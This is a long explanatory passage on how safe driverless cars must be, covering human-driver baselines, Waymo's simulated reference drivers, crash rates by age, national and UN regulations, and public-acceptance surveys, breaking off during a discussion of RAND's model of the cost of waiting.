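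A gain of a third looks small beside NHTSA's often-quoted estimate that driver error contributes to 94% of crashes, mainly because distraction is common but raises crash risk only moderately. If half of all driving is distracted and has twice the crash rate of the other half, the average rate is 1.5 times the lower rate, so eliminating distraction would prevent a third of crashes. Drunk driving is much more dangerous but was too rare in the study to affect the result much. Sober, attentive drivers also misjudge gaps and speeds, which counts as driver error, and other drivers can still hit them from behind at red lights.

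The true gain is probably somewhat larger than a third, because the model driver is probably safer than Goodall's estimate. That estimate gives model driving almost the same crash rate as attentive driving as a whole, which includes attentive people who were tired or reckless. This would mean that tiredness and recklessness add almost no risk when the driver is paying attention, so the odds ratio of 2 probably does not quite fit the other numbers.

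Goodall's suggested benchmarks subtract a third from both the injury rate and the death rate. That seems too lenient for deaths, since alcohol is a much bigger factor in deaths than in injuries. People can also drive more safely than the model driver. Volunteers with a child in the back seat had half the model driver's crash rate, perhaps because they took more care or because family trips tend to be in daylight and on familiar roads.

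An advantage of this benchmark is that it takes relatively few miles to test, because minor crashes are common. Goodall calculated that 222,400 miles without a crash would be enough to show, with 95% confidence, that a machine was at least as safe as the model driver. Showing that it was at least as safe as the average driver in terms of deaths would take 275 million miles without a death. But even a scraped bumper caused by another driver would end the crash-free run.

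### A simulated driver who never looks away

A crash rate cannot show what a good driver would have done in a particular emergency. In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues also doubted that statistics can isolate the model driver, because people who put down their phones often find another distraction. Swapping one distraction for another makes it hard to predict what a phone ban would achieve, but it matters less when setting a standard for a machine.

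Waymo researchers used a simulated driver as their standard. They called it NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on the conflict") and conceded that no such person exists, since everybody looks away from the road sometimes.

The hard part is deciding how fast this driver should react. Some models, including one in a UN regulation on automated lane keeping, use a fixed reaction time. But people react quickly to a car that swerves in front of them and more slowly to one that creeps out of a side street. *Modeling Road User Response Timing in Naturalistic Traffic Conflicts* (Engström, Liu and colleagues, 2022) therefore ties the reaction time to how quickly evidence of danger builds up.

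An analyst first writes down what a driver would expect, for example that a car waiting in a side street will stay there, and then the surprising alternative, that it is pulling out. The analyst then marks when the surprising evidence begins and when it is complete. The time between the two is the ramp-up time. A statistical model, fitted to real crashes and near-crashes in which the driver was looking at the road, converts the ramp-up time into a reaction time.

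Suppose the model sets reaction time at 0.6 seconds plus three-quarters of the ramp-up time (invented figures). The simulated driver reacts after 0.9 seconds if a car swerves across the road and the danger becomes obvious in 0.4 seconds, but after 2.1 seconds if a car creeps out and the danger takes two seconds to become obvious.

NIEON then brakes about as hard as people did in real emergencies, up to 8.3 metres per second squared, with or without a swerve. At 45 mph, this braking stops a car in about 27 metres. A driver who starts braking half a second too late covers another 10 metres first and hits the obstacle at about 29 mph. A small error in the assumed reaction time can therefore change whether the simulated human crashes.

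Scanlon and colleagues compared NIEON with Waymo's software in fatal crashes that happened in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. An outside engineering firm, which did not know the work was for Waymo, reconstructed 91 of them from police reports, photographs and other records. The researchers excluded crashes that did not suit the software, such as those on faster roads, and simulated the remaining 72 with the software in place of one of the original drivers.

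In 52 simulations the software replaced the person who had started the crash, and it avoided all 52 crashes by not doing what that person had done. In the other 39 it replaced someone who had to respond to another road user's mistake. In three of these, someone drove into the back of the car, and the software could do nothing to prevent it. It avoided 20 more crashes without an emergency manoeuvre, for example by slowing down early. The remaining 16 were emergencies, in which the researchers also tried NIEON.

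| Result in the 16 emergencies | Waymo's software | Simulated attentive driver |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Crashes avoided | 12 | 10 |
| Reduction in serious injury risk | 93% | 84% |

All six crashes that NIEON failed to avoid involved another vehicle turning left across its path. In three of them, NIEON had not begun to brake or swerve before impact. The software did better mainly because it reacted earlier.

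The margin is only two crashes out of 16, all from one suburb, and Waymo built both the software and the simulated human. However, NIEON had one unfair advantage over a real driver, who has to choose a single response. The researchers simulated braking alone, braking while swerving left and braking while swerving right, then kept the best result.

A more serious limitation is that NIEON takes over from Waymo's software only when the emergency begins, so it starts at the same speed and in the same position as Waymo's car. It can show whether an attentive person would have braked sooner after a child ran into the road, but not whether a careful person would already have been driving more slowly near a school. The 84% also partly reflects Waymo's careful driving before the emergency.

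Waymo has since introduced a successor, ReD (Reference Driver), that is meant to fill this gap. Waymo (2026) describes it as a benchmark for a "careful and competent" human. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) explains how the underlying model works. The model repeatedly predicts several ways the other vehicle might move, at first assuming it will probably follow the rules of the road. As events depart from those expectations, a measure of surprise builds up. Once it passes a threshold, the model drops its current plan and looks for a new one that avoids a collision while staying on the road and, where possible, in its lane. The model also has human limits, such as the 0.2 seconds it takes to move a foot between pedals.

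Schumann and colleagues tuned the model by hand to match human behaviour in two situations, a car braking ahead and an oncoming car crossing into the driver's lane. They then tested it with the same settings in a third, a car failing to give way at an intersection. This is a fair test of whether the model generalises, but all three situations are sudden conflicts between two vehicles, with no pedestrians. They provide little evidence for Waymo's claim that ReD can represent how a good driver keeps dangerous situations from arising. Much of the human data also came from ordinary volunteers in driving simulators. A model that reproduces their behaviour is realistic, but that doesn't show it is careful and competent.

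Scanlon and colleagues point out that human performance varies from hour to hour, and that an average crash rate includes the hours when people are tired, drunk or looking at a phone. A machine that always reacted like an average person would have no such hours, so it would probably crash less than the average driver.

### Whose trips the machine replaces

A driverless car with 300 police-reported crashes per 100 million miles would, by the AAA Foundation's age-specific rates, crash less often than drivers aged 80 and over (432) and slightly less often than drivers in their 40s (314). It would crash about as often as drivers in their 70s (301) and more often than drivers in their 60s.

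The table shows what happens if this machine drives 100 million miles in place of different people.

| Trips that the machine takes over | Crashes without the machine | Crashes with it | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All from drivers aged 20–24 | 572 | 300 | 272 fewer |
| All from drivers aged 80 and over | 432 | 300 | 132 fewer |
| All from drivers in their 40s | 314 | 300 | 14 fewer |
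| Half from drivers in their 40s, half trips that nobody would have driven | 157 | 300 | 143 more |

The same machine nearly halves crashes in the first row and almost doubles them in the last. To prevent as many crashes as possible, a company would prioritise customers in their early 20s, particularly on Saturday nights, over retired people.

The gain from replacing the oldest drivers is also less certain than it appears in the table. Because of low-mileage bias, the comparison is fair only if the machine's rate of 300 comes from the same busy local streets these drivers use. And a careful 82-year-old might well be safer than the machine.

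Older people remain fragile when they stop driving and become passengers. Suppose an 85-year-old man with a crash rate of 432 switches from driving to riding in the driverless car. His chance of being in a crash falls by 31%, and so does his chance of dying in one, if the crashes are equally severe. But by Li and colleagues' figures, a crash is 4.3 times as likely to kill him as a middle-aged man, so he is still about four times as likely to die per mile as a man in his 40s who drives himself.

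To bring the older man's risk down to the younger man's, the driverless car would have to crash only about 73 times per 100 million miles, 77% less often than the younger man does. Waymo's reported reduction in injury crashes is about that large. A car that avoided side impacts at intersections, which are especially deadly for older people, might not need a crash rate quite that low. A 31% lower crash rate benefits a cyclist in the next lane regardless of the passenger's age.

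Many potential passengers of driverless cars have already given up driving. If a passenger would otherwise have got a lift from a daughter, the right comparison is the daughter's driving, including her drive home alone. If the passenger would otherwise have stayed at home, the car replaces no driver, and any crash is an additional one. Such a trip can still be worth making, because people seem to lose a lot when they can no longer get about, but it cannot count as a safety improvement.

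### What the law requires

Most laws written for automated vehicles compare them with a competent driver, not an average one, and largely leave manufacturers to work out what that means in numbers.

| Rule | Standard | Where it stands |
| --- | --- | --- |
| UN Regulation 157 | No more risk than a competently and carefully driven vehicle | Covers Level 3 lane-keeping systems |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | The same | Covers approval of Level 4 vehicles |
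| German regulation of 2022 | Inconsistent, partly average human driving | Covers German permits for automated vehicles |
| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | At least as safe as careful and competent drivers | Passed, but depends on further rules |
| New UN rules | At least as safe as a competent and careful driver | Adopted June 2026 |
| US federal law | No unreasonable risk to safety | In force, mainly applied after release |

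In an early proposal for a standard, a German government ethics commission recommended in 2017 that automated vehicles should cause less harm overall than human drivers. Engineers now call this a positive risk balance. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, note that people usually express it in deaths per mile, although a fuller version would also count injuries and check whether the risk to pedestrians and cyclists had increased. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that the commission also proposed ethical limits, for example that a car facing an unavoidable crash must not choose its victims by their personal characteristics.

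The German regulation that followed is inconsistent. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025) found that one clause accepts the level of danger typical of local traffic, while another requires evidence that the vehicle is safer than human-driven ones. Other clauses withdraw a permit if danger to life "cannot be ruled out", a condition that no vehicle could meet, with or without a human driver.

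UN Regulation 157 and the EU's 2022 regulation are clearer. Both define a risk as unreasonable if it is higher overall than that of a competently and carefully driven vehicle. The UN regulation also distinguishes crashes that a competent and careful driver could have foreseen and prevented from those that nobody could have. Its annex contains a mathematical model of the competent driver, which Cieslik, Expósito Jiménez and colleagues (2023), in *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks*, trace to a proposal from Japan. Regulators can use such a model to judge a vehicle's response to a single emergency, which they cannot do with an average crash rate.

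The EU regulation ties the comparison to the vehicle's own operating domain. *Risk Management Core* (Salem, Kirschbaum and colleagues, 2024) points out that the regulation also makes the manufacturer choose the criteria for acceptable remaining risk, which could, for example, be based on accident statistics. A company can therefore set its own target and report meeting it, although it still needs to persuade the approval authority.

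Suppose the invented machine, with 300 crashes per 100 million miles, replaces only drivers in their 40s, who have 314. It then has a positive risk balance. But if a competent driver of that age crashes a third less often than average, as Goodall's estimate suggests, the competent rate is about 209, and the machine falls far short of that standard. To defend a gain of only 4%, a manufacturer would have to show that competent drivers crash nearly as often as the average driver their age.

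On 24 June 2026 a UN forum on vehicle standards adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The manufacturer must present a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that the system poses no unreasonable risk. Global Issues' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the system must perform at least as well as a competent human driver, and that the manufacturer must keep monitoring and reporting its performance on the road. The rules exclude systems that rely on modifying themselves by learning as they drive, according to Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*. That restriction helps with the problem of combining miles from different software versions, since the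 driving software can change only through a deliberate update.

There are two sets of rules, a UN Regulation (No. 185) and a Global Technical Regulation (No. 26). Countries must implement the second through their own rulemaking, as Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explained before the vote, so its adoption alone did not change what companies must do in the United States. The EU generally treats UN Regulations as mandatory for vehicle approval but can amend them. The FIA, the international motoring federation, welcomed the rules but called them a beginning, not a "definitive validation" of the technology (FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026)).

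Britain's 2024 Act requires ministers to write safety principles that will make automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". It separately requires that a vehicle have an acceptably low risk of breaking traffic law. Nolte and colleagues considered it the most consistent of the laws they reviewed, though it defines neither safety nor risk. When they reviewed it in early 2025, the government had not issued the detailed rules, and without those nobody can say how an inspector would decide whether a vehicle meets the "careful and competent" standard.

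In the United States, by contrast, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA can order a recall if it finds a defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety. A vehicle can comply with every federal standard and still have such a defect. Koopman and Widen say that the agency looks for a specific fault or a pattern of incidents, and that it has not historically weighed a vehicle's overall record against that of human drivers. One recall involved a driving system that rolled through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph.

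A low average crash rate is therefore not much of a defence in the United States. Waymo had to fix how its cars behaved around school buses even though its crash rate was far below that of human drivers. But because no approval based on crash rates is required, a company can also start a service, unless a state stops it, before anyone has shown that its cars are as safe as the average driver, let alone a competent one.

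### Objections to a statistical test

Koopman and Widen object to using a positive risk balance as the only test of safety. They doubt anyone can establish a fair human baseline, but they mainly argue that even a perfectly measured average would leave out things that matter.

An overall safety figure doesn't show who gets hurt, as in Goodall's example of a vehicle that saves 900 lives overall but kills 100 more pedestrians. It also doesn't account for lawbreaking. Koopman and Widen imagine a study showing that rolling through stop signs improves overall safety by reducing rear-end crashes. They think people would still consider a car programmed to do this unreasonably dangerous, and that its maker could be liable for negligence if the car hit a pedestrian it had not detected.

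Crash rates also leave out some harm. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 incidents in which robotaxis interfered with its work, in some cases by stopping in the way. Nobody has definitively shown that any of these incidents led to an injury. Stopping may even have been the safest thing for the car to do, if safety means only avoiding collisions. Eleven of the incidents were in or near the Tenderloin, a small, poor district with many emergency calls, so a citywide average would understate the problem there.

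Koopman and Widen would define safety as meeting a set of constraints. A positive risk balance could be one of them, alongside limits on particular kinds of risk and a duty to obey traffic law. A car that failed any of these would not be acceptably safe, however good its average safety record.

Nolte and colleagues reply that engineers do not need a new definition of risk. The usual one combines the probability of harm with its severity, and harm can include lost mobility or broken laws as well as injuries. They think Koopman and Widen's broader term, "loss", mostly moves the difficulty from one word to another. That criticism of the wording is fair, but the simple statistical test is still inadequate, since someone has to count those other harms.

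*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes how Waymo groups simulated emergencies by the type of conflict and the other road user involved. The software has to do about as well as NIEON, or better, in each group, so a good result with cars should not hide a bad one with cyclists. Waymo does not require it to beat NIEON in every scenario, partly because NIEON's result is always the best of its three manoeuvres.

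This answers much of the objection about pedestrians, if the groups are narrow enough and outsiders can check them. A group for all pedestrians could still hide poor performance with children. The method doesn't test for blocked fire engines, because it only covers how the car responds when another road user does something surprising. It also doesn't weight the scenarios by how often they happen, so the results cannot predict a crash rate, and Waymo needs the road statistics as well.

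Koopman and Widen admit that some constraints could make a vehicle less safe overall, and they give no general rule for deciding when one is worth adding. If each interested group can add a constraint, a car that would save many lives might never qualify. A ban on rolling through stop signs probably does little harm, but a requirement that no group of road users be worse off by any amount could do a great deal, and it would be almost impossible to verify for small groups.

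They also acknowledge that people make every mistake on their list. But society does not judge people by averages alone either. A driver who hasn't crashed in forty years still gets a ticket for running a stop sign. Judging a machine by both its average record and its individual mistakes holds it to much the same rules as a person.

Another problem with a statistical test is that the statistics do not exist before release. Koopman and Wagner describe a developer that has collected 100 million miles of road data, used it to build 10 billion miles of simulation, and checked the results with 10 million miles of road tests. A hazard that occurs on average once in 100 million miles has a 37% chance of not appearing in the road data, and the simulation may then omit it too.

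One missing hazard of that kind would hardly matter, but many together could. If there are 50 different ones, each equally rare, about 18 will probably be missing from the data. Together, those 18 would occur about once every 5.4 million miles, so a fleet as large as Waymo's would meet one every week or two. If many of those encounters were fatal, the developer's confident prediction of a positive risk balance would be badly wrong.

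Koopman and Wagner propose what they call a positive trust balance. A developer would need good evidence that its car will be safe enough, sound engineering and a strong safety culture. It would also have to commit to learning from near misses after release, rather than waiting for deaths to accumulate. Cieslik and colleagues list much the same elements when they describe the UN's work on validation, and the 2026 rules make some of them mandatory by requiring an audited safety management system and monitoring on the road.

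The weakness of this approach is that a company with a good reputation and an unsafe car might pass, at least for a while. A safety culture is also harder to audit than a crash count. The approach is most convincing for a small first fleet, because cars that were less safe than expected would do limited harm before the data exposed the problem. A company that wants to put thousands of cars on the road should already have a crash record, so a regulator has much less reason to rely on trust instead.

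## What people say they will accept

Laws that hold a machine to the standard of a competent driver do not settle how safe it must be before the public will tolerate it. Researchers have asked people what level of risk they would accept, and most of the answers are strict. Surveys from 2026 point to a more basic obstacle: only about one American in five thinks a driverless car is at least as safe to ride in as a car driven by an average person.

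### Acceptable death rates

Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, surveyed 499 residents of Tianjin, China. They asked 239 about human-driven cars and the other 260 about self-driving ones. Because each person answered about only one type of car, nobody could notice a double standard in their own answers and correct for it.

In *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, Liu, Wang and Vincent gave respondents a death rate in each question, ranging from one death a year for every 1,000 people to one for every 10 million. Respondents chose between "never accept", "hard to accept", "easy to accept" and "fully accept". For each rate, the researchers calculated the share of people who chose "easy to accept" or "fully accept". That share fell by about the same number of percentage points with every tenfold rise in risk. The researchers fitted a line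 to each group's answers and used it to find the death rate that a given share of people would accept.

Half of the Tianjin respondents would accept 2.1 deaths a year per million people from human driving, but only 0.5 from self-driving cars. On average across a range of acceptance levels, respondents wanted self-driving cars to be 4.7 times as safe as human driving.

A modest difference in acceptance can produce a multiple of that size. Suppose, using invented figures, that each tenfold rise in risk lowers acceptance by 20 percentage points, and that acceptance is 13 points lower for a machine than for a human at every level of risk. To close that gap, the machine's risk has to fall by a factor of 10^(13/20), or about 4.5. If people were more sensitive to risk, and each tenfold rise lowered acceptance by 40 points, the factor would be only 2.1. Liu, Wang and Vincent concede that people struggle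 with very small numbers, so part of the multiple may come from that difficulty rather than from a wish for more safety.

The Tianjin survey also gave rates by distance. Goodall converts the answers to 0.20 deaths per 100 million miles for human driving and 0.028 for automated driving, compared with an actual US rate of 1.13 in 2018. Half the respondents would accept human driving only if its death rate were less than a fifth of that US rate, and automated driving only if its death rate were a fortieth of it.

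Those comparisons are probably too harsh, because the survey's instructions understated the danger of driving. Respondents read that the United States had 1.7 deaths per billion vehicle-kilometres, or about 0.27 per 100 million miles, which is a quarter of the real rate. Goodall could not find a source for the figure. The 0.20 for human drivers is only 27% below the stated rate. Respondents may have taken that rate as normal and asked for something a little better. If so, both groups would have accepted more deaths had they been told the true rate. The ratio between the groups should be more reliable, since both read the same statistics.

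The answers are also a poor guide to behaviour. Only half of the Tianjin respondents would accept human driving even if its death rate were about 90 times lower than the World Health Organization's estimate of China's actual rate, yet the respondents presumably still travelled by road.

Liu, Wang and Vincent repeated the survey with 549 people in South Korea, who wanted self-driving cars to be 5.5 times as safe in terms of deaths. The multiples for injuries were lower, at 4.0 in Korea and 2.4 in China. Waymo's reported 82% reduction in injury crashes makes its cars about 5.6 times as safe as human drivers, which exceeds both injury multiples. Under the harshest assumptions about the human baseline, the reduction is 57%, which makes them 2.3 times as safe, just below the Chinese multiple and well below the Korean one.

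As a check, the researchers asked 120 Koreans to imagine a self-driving taxi five times as safe as the average human driver. They rated the acceptability of the risk at 4.6 on a scale of 1 to 10, the same score an earlier group had given a taxi with a human driver. This is weaker support for the multiple than it seems, because the researchers did not test a taxi two or three times as safe. A self-driving taxi of average safety had scored 4.0, so making it five times as safe raised the score by only about 0.6 points.

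### "Safer than me"

Nees (2019), in *Safer than the average human driver (who is less safe than me)?*, asked people to rank drivers by safety instead of judging tiny probabilities. He had 504 Americans, recruited online, place themselves and an acceptable self-driving car in a ranking of all drivers. Goodall reports that 81% rated themselves safer than the median driver, although only half of drivers can be. The typical respondent claimed to be safer than 74% of drivers. Before allowing a self-driving car on public streets, 66% wanted it to be safer than they were, and the typical respondent wanted it to rank about nine percentile points higher than themselves.

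Suppose a driver at the 50th percentile believes she is at the 74th. If she wants a machine nine percentile points better than herself, she will ask for one at the 83rd. If she knew her true rank, she would ask for one at the 59th. Goodall points out that a survey cannot easily show which of the two she wants.

It is also unclear how the percentiles translate into crash rates. Most of Nees's respondents wanted a driverless car between the 95th and 99th percentiles of human drivers, perhaps because they wanted it to match the best drivers, regardless of how they rated their own driving. Many people never crash in their lives, so a car at the 99th percentile might not be allowed a single crash, even one caused by another driver.

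Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, investigated why people make such demands in three studies with 4,566 Americans. In the first, 1,745 people estimated what share of crashes would disappear if everyone drove as they did. The median answer was 66%, twice the reduction Goodall estimated for a competent driver. An average driver who believed this about herself might turn down a car that crashes 50% less than average, even though it would halve her risk.

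The 66% somewhat exaggerates people's overconfidence. Respondents could not say that they were worse than average, and a few very dangerous drivers can raise the average risk so much that most people really are safer than average. The second study therefore asked 896 people for a percentile, and the median answer was the 76th.

In both studies, people who rated their own driving highly demanded more safety from a self-driving car. Only 11% of respondents in the first study would ride in one that was 10% safer than the average driver. The researchers also found algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on an algorithm even when it performs as well as a person. They asked half the respondents the same questions about a ride-hail driver with a known safety record. At high levels of safety, more people would ride with the human driver than in an equally safe self-driving car. The second study's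 instructions may have confused some people, because they explained safety as a percentage cut in the risk of death and then asked for a percentile.

The third study tested whether overconfidence causes the strict demands. In May 2018 the researchers told half of 1,925 participants that most people overrate themselves, using driving as one example. These participants placed their own driving at the 61st percentile on average, while the others placed theirs at the 73rd. They also asked for less safety from a human driver, but their demands of a self-driving car hardly changed. Overconfidence makes "safer than me" a strict standard, but a single short lesson to correct it did not make people accept a less safe self-driving car.

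### Blame for the same crash

People might also hold machines to a higher standard because they judge a machine's mistakes more harshly. In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, 198 participants each read six stories in which a driver's mistake led to a crash. The researchers varied whether the driver was a human or a machine and whether the situation was simple or complex. Participants blamed machines more than humans in both simple and complex situations, but they blamed both drivers less when the situation was complex.

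*Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018) describes three studies with a different result, in which people often blamed machine drivers about as much as human drivers in the same role. Some of these studies concerned cars with one human and one machine driver, either or both of whom made an error. This set-up may explain the different result, because participants had to divide the blame between two drivers instead of assessing one.

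When a human could have stepped in, people tend to blame the human. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, participants recognised that a driver whose mind had wandered was less able to intervene, yet they still held that driver mainly responsible. Earlier studies cited there found that people blame the vehicle or its maker instead when the car has no steering wheel, pedals or other way for a person to take over. Passengers in driverless taxis usually cannot take over, so a carmaker whose Level 2 system fails may get much less blame than a driverless taxi company would for the same failure.

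All of this concerns blame for a single crash in a short written story. It does not show how people would judge a fleet that caused more outrage per crash but had far fewer crashes.

### What people believe now

Recent polls show that few people know about Waymo's record or are persuaded by it. The polls mostly ask about comfort and belief rather than acceptable death rates, so they cannot show whether people's thresholds have changed as that record has grown. YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026) asked 1,112 Americans these questions in May.

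| Which is safer? | Human-driven car | Driverless car | No difference or not sure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| To ride in now, if an average person drives | 65% | 7% | 27% |
| To ride in now, if you drive | 72% | 8% | 21% |
| For a pedestrian at a crosswalk now | 61% | 11% | 27% |
| To ride in 50 years from now, if an average person drives | 34% | 30% | 36% |

Most of these people think driverless cars are less safe than even the average driver, so they can reject the cars without holding machines to a special standard. The share who preferred the human-driven car was only seven percentage points higher when the respondent was the driver, which suggests that overrating one's own driving explains little of the distrust.

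The crosswalk answers are surprising because a driverless car's lower crash rate ought to appeal to people on foot. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026) cites a 2018 study by Hulse and colleagues in which pedestrians and cyclists viewed automated vehicles more favourably than regular drivers did. YouGov, by contrast, asked everyone, including people who nearly always drive, to imagine crossing the street. The same paper criticises researchers for usually asking how risky machines seem and rarely asking how risky the human drivers around them seem. YouGov asked about both, and 81% of Americans said they would feel safe as a passenger in a car driven by a person, compared with 29% in a driverless one.

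People who have ridden in driverless cars are much more positive about them than people who haven't. Bishop's *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* (2026), a survey of 5,119 US adults, found that 40% of past riders would be extremely or very comfortable riding in one, compared with 5% of everyone else. But past riders are so rare that more than two-thirds of the people who would be this comfortable had never ridden in one. Self-selection could therefore explain the whole gap, if the people who tried driverless cars were those who already felt comfortable with them.

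Comparing cities partly avoids this problem, since few people choose where to live because of robotaxis. Kothari's *Americans Are Warming Up To Robotaxis* reports a market-research poll of more than 3,000 consumers, in which 52% of those in Waymo's service areas thought robotaxis should be legal, compared with 34% elsewhere. Even in those areas, only about 30% of parents would let their children ride in one. The cities where Waymo launched first may already have been friendlier to new technology.

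Few people in Los Angeles County think driverless cars are safe from accidents, even though the cars operate there. In the University of Southern California's LABarometer survey (2026) of 1,280 county residents, 9% rated driverless cars as safe from accidents and 12% said the same of Uber and Lyft, a difference that could be due to chance. More people rated driverless cars as safe from harassment or crime (23%, against 17% for Uber and Lyft), and women accounted for nearly all of that difference. Some passengers may therefore choose a driverless taxi to avoid harassment or crime while doubting that it drives well.

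Older people are the most wary. In the YouGov survey, 47% of those aged 65 and over were very worried about driverless cars, compared with 26% of people under 30, and 73% wanted much more regulation, compared with 30%. *America meets the self-driving car* (Batur and Pendyala, 2026) reports a survey of 8,567 adults in which 1.1% of people aged 65 and over had ridden in a driverless car, compared with 12.8% of those aged 25 to 44. *Majority of UK drivers do not trust fully self-driving cars, survey shows* (Huseyin, 2025) reports that 46% of British drivers over 65 would "definitely not" ride in one.

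This caution matters because people who can no longer drive have more to gain from a driverless car than most. But it may be reasonable, because they are more easily hurt in a crash and so have good reason to ask for a lower crash rate.

YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars*, from November 2026, found that Britons were the most wary, with 73% uneasy about driverless cars. In a June 2026 poll for the London Assembly, 42% of Londoners opposed autonomous passenger vehicles in the city and 29% were in favour. Their most common worry was how the vehicles would respond to unexpected situations such as emergencies. That worry is reasonable, given that California barred Waymo from freeways after its cars drove into construction zones.

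### What newspaper readers see

Most people know about driverless cars and dangerous older drivers through the news. *News Coverage of Older Drivers' Fatal Car Crashes*, by Ichikawa, Tanaka and colleagues, examined whether the news gives a fair picture of older drivers in Japan. It compared police records of 12,987 fatal crashes from 2016 to 2020 with articles in the country's two best-selling newspapers. The table shows the share of crashes that one of them, the Yomiuri Shimbun, reported.

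| Type of fatal crash | At-fault driver under 30 | 30–69 | 70 and over |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 39% | 35% | 31% |
| Killed a child of junior high school age or younger | 37% | 43% | 61% |
| Involved no other vehicle, person or object | 150% | 65% | 29% |

(The researchers found the 150% hard to interpret. Part of the reason may be that police counted only deaths within 24 hours, while the newspaper articles probably included some later ones.)

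Neither newspaper over-reported older drivers' fatal crashes as a whole, but both were more likely to cover a child's death if the driver was old. They were less likely to cover crashes in which the car hit nothing else and the people killed were its driver or passengers. Ichikawa and colleagues suggest that readers may think older drivers' fatal crashes mostly kill other people, when many kill only the driver.

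The distortion is numerically modest. Older drivers caused 23 of the crashes that killed children, and the Yomiuri reported 14 of these, among the 889 fatal crashes by older drivers that it covered. It reported older drivers' solo crashes about as often as their fatal crashes overall (29% and 31%), but younger drivers' solo crashes got far more coverage.

But the researchers counted each crash once, so a crash that filled the front pages for a month had the same weight as one that got a paragraph. An earlier study they cite found that opinion articles about older drivers increased suddenly after high-profile crashes, particularly ones that killed children. The reaction to a few terrible crashes could therefore shape opinion even if newspapers are fairly even-handed in choosing which crashes to report.

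Shariff and colleagues observe that none of the other roughly 37,000 US road deaths in 2018 got nearly as much attention as the one that a self-driving Uber test car caused. This is very likely true, but they did not count articles. A fair test would compare news reports with federal crash records, as the Japanese study did with police files, and measure how much space each crash received. Newspapers probably cover nearly every fatal driverless crash because there are so few, whereas the Yomiuri reported 45% of all fatal crashes and the Asahi Shimbun 22%. Readers would then hear about a much larger share of fatal crashes by driverless cars than by human drivers, and nothing about the crashes that driverless cars avoided.

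### Bias or good reasons

Some of the demand for extra safety looks like a bias. Shariff and colleagues describe experiments on betrayal aversion, people's particular dislike of being harmed by something meant to protect them. Participants preferred a vaccine with a 2% chance of not working to one with a 1% chance of not working and a 0.01% chance of causing harm itself, although the second was safer overall. People may react the same way when a car sold as a way to prevent human error kills someone.

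Fear also matters, even when people are told that the risk is equal. Liu, Wang and Vincent asked 273 Korean students about a taxi of average safety, driven by either a person or a machine. The students were less willing to ride with the machine, and fear accounted for about three times as much of the difference as distrust did. In their judgments of whether the risk was acceptable, distrust mattered but fear did not. These are correlations between answers given in one sitting, so they do not prove causation.

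Distrust can be a sensible reason to ask for a wide margin of safety. Suppose a company says that its car crashes half as often as human drivers, and a passenger thinks there is a 30% chance that the claim is wrong and the car crashes twice as often. The crash rate she should expect, compared with a human driver's, is:

0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 2 = 0.95

The promised improvement has shrunk from 50% to 5%. The surveys asked people to take the machine's safety as given, but respondents may not have been able to put their doubts aside. Those doubts were reasonable in 2018, when no driverless fleet had a long record. They are harder to justify today for Waymo on city streets, but still reasonable for a company that publishes little safety data.

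Giving up the wheel cannot explain why people preferred a human driver to a machine in the studies by Shariff and colleagues and by Liu, Wang and Vincent. Both studies compared the machine with a hired driver, so the passenger would not be driving in either case, although a passenger can at least ask a human driver to slow down. People who would otherwise drive themselves do lose control, and 73% of the British drivers in Huseyin's report would trust their own judgement over the car's.

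Some objections have little to do with crash rates. CoMotion's *Robotaxis' public opinion problem* describes a US poll in which 42% of people rejected self-driving taxis even if assured that they were 100% safe. Some may not have believed the assurance. Others may have had different reasons, since 59% of Americans in the YouGov survey listed lost jobs as a disadvantage of driverless taxis and 40% listed confusion over who is liable after a crash. A Texas poll reported by Ardary (2026) in *Poll* found support for self-driving vehicles, as well as for stronger safety standards and more accountability from the companies.

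A better safety record should reduce demands that come from doubts about safety, but it doesn't settle who is accountable for a crash. Batur and Pendyala's results fit this distinction. People who had ridden in a driverless car were about three times as likely as others to trust AI-powered transport, though this may partly be because people who already trusted it were more likely to ride. Yet they were no less likely to want a way to take manual control, or to want communities to have a say in how AI is used on their roads. About three-quarters of all respondents wanted each of these.

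## Whether human-level safety is enough

Most people in the surveys would keep a machine off the road until it was several times as safe as a human driver. If the machine already kills fewer people per mile than human drivers do, more people die because of that delay. This is one argument for releasing machines as soon as they are as safe as people or slightly safer. Another is consistency, since governments already license people who may be more dangerous than the machine.

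### The cost of waiting

RAND's *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 report by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, compared three rules for selling automated cars to the public. The most permissive allows sales once the cars are 10% safer than the average driver. The other two delay sales until the cars are 75% or 90% safer.

*RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) describes a model that estimates the deaths in each year with and without automated cars. The user has to supply the assumptions, which include how much people would drive without automated cars, how much safer human-driven cars become, how quickly automated cars spread, how much extra travel they cause, and how safe they are at first and later. The model does not predict which assumptions will hold.

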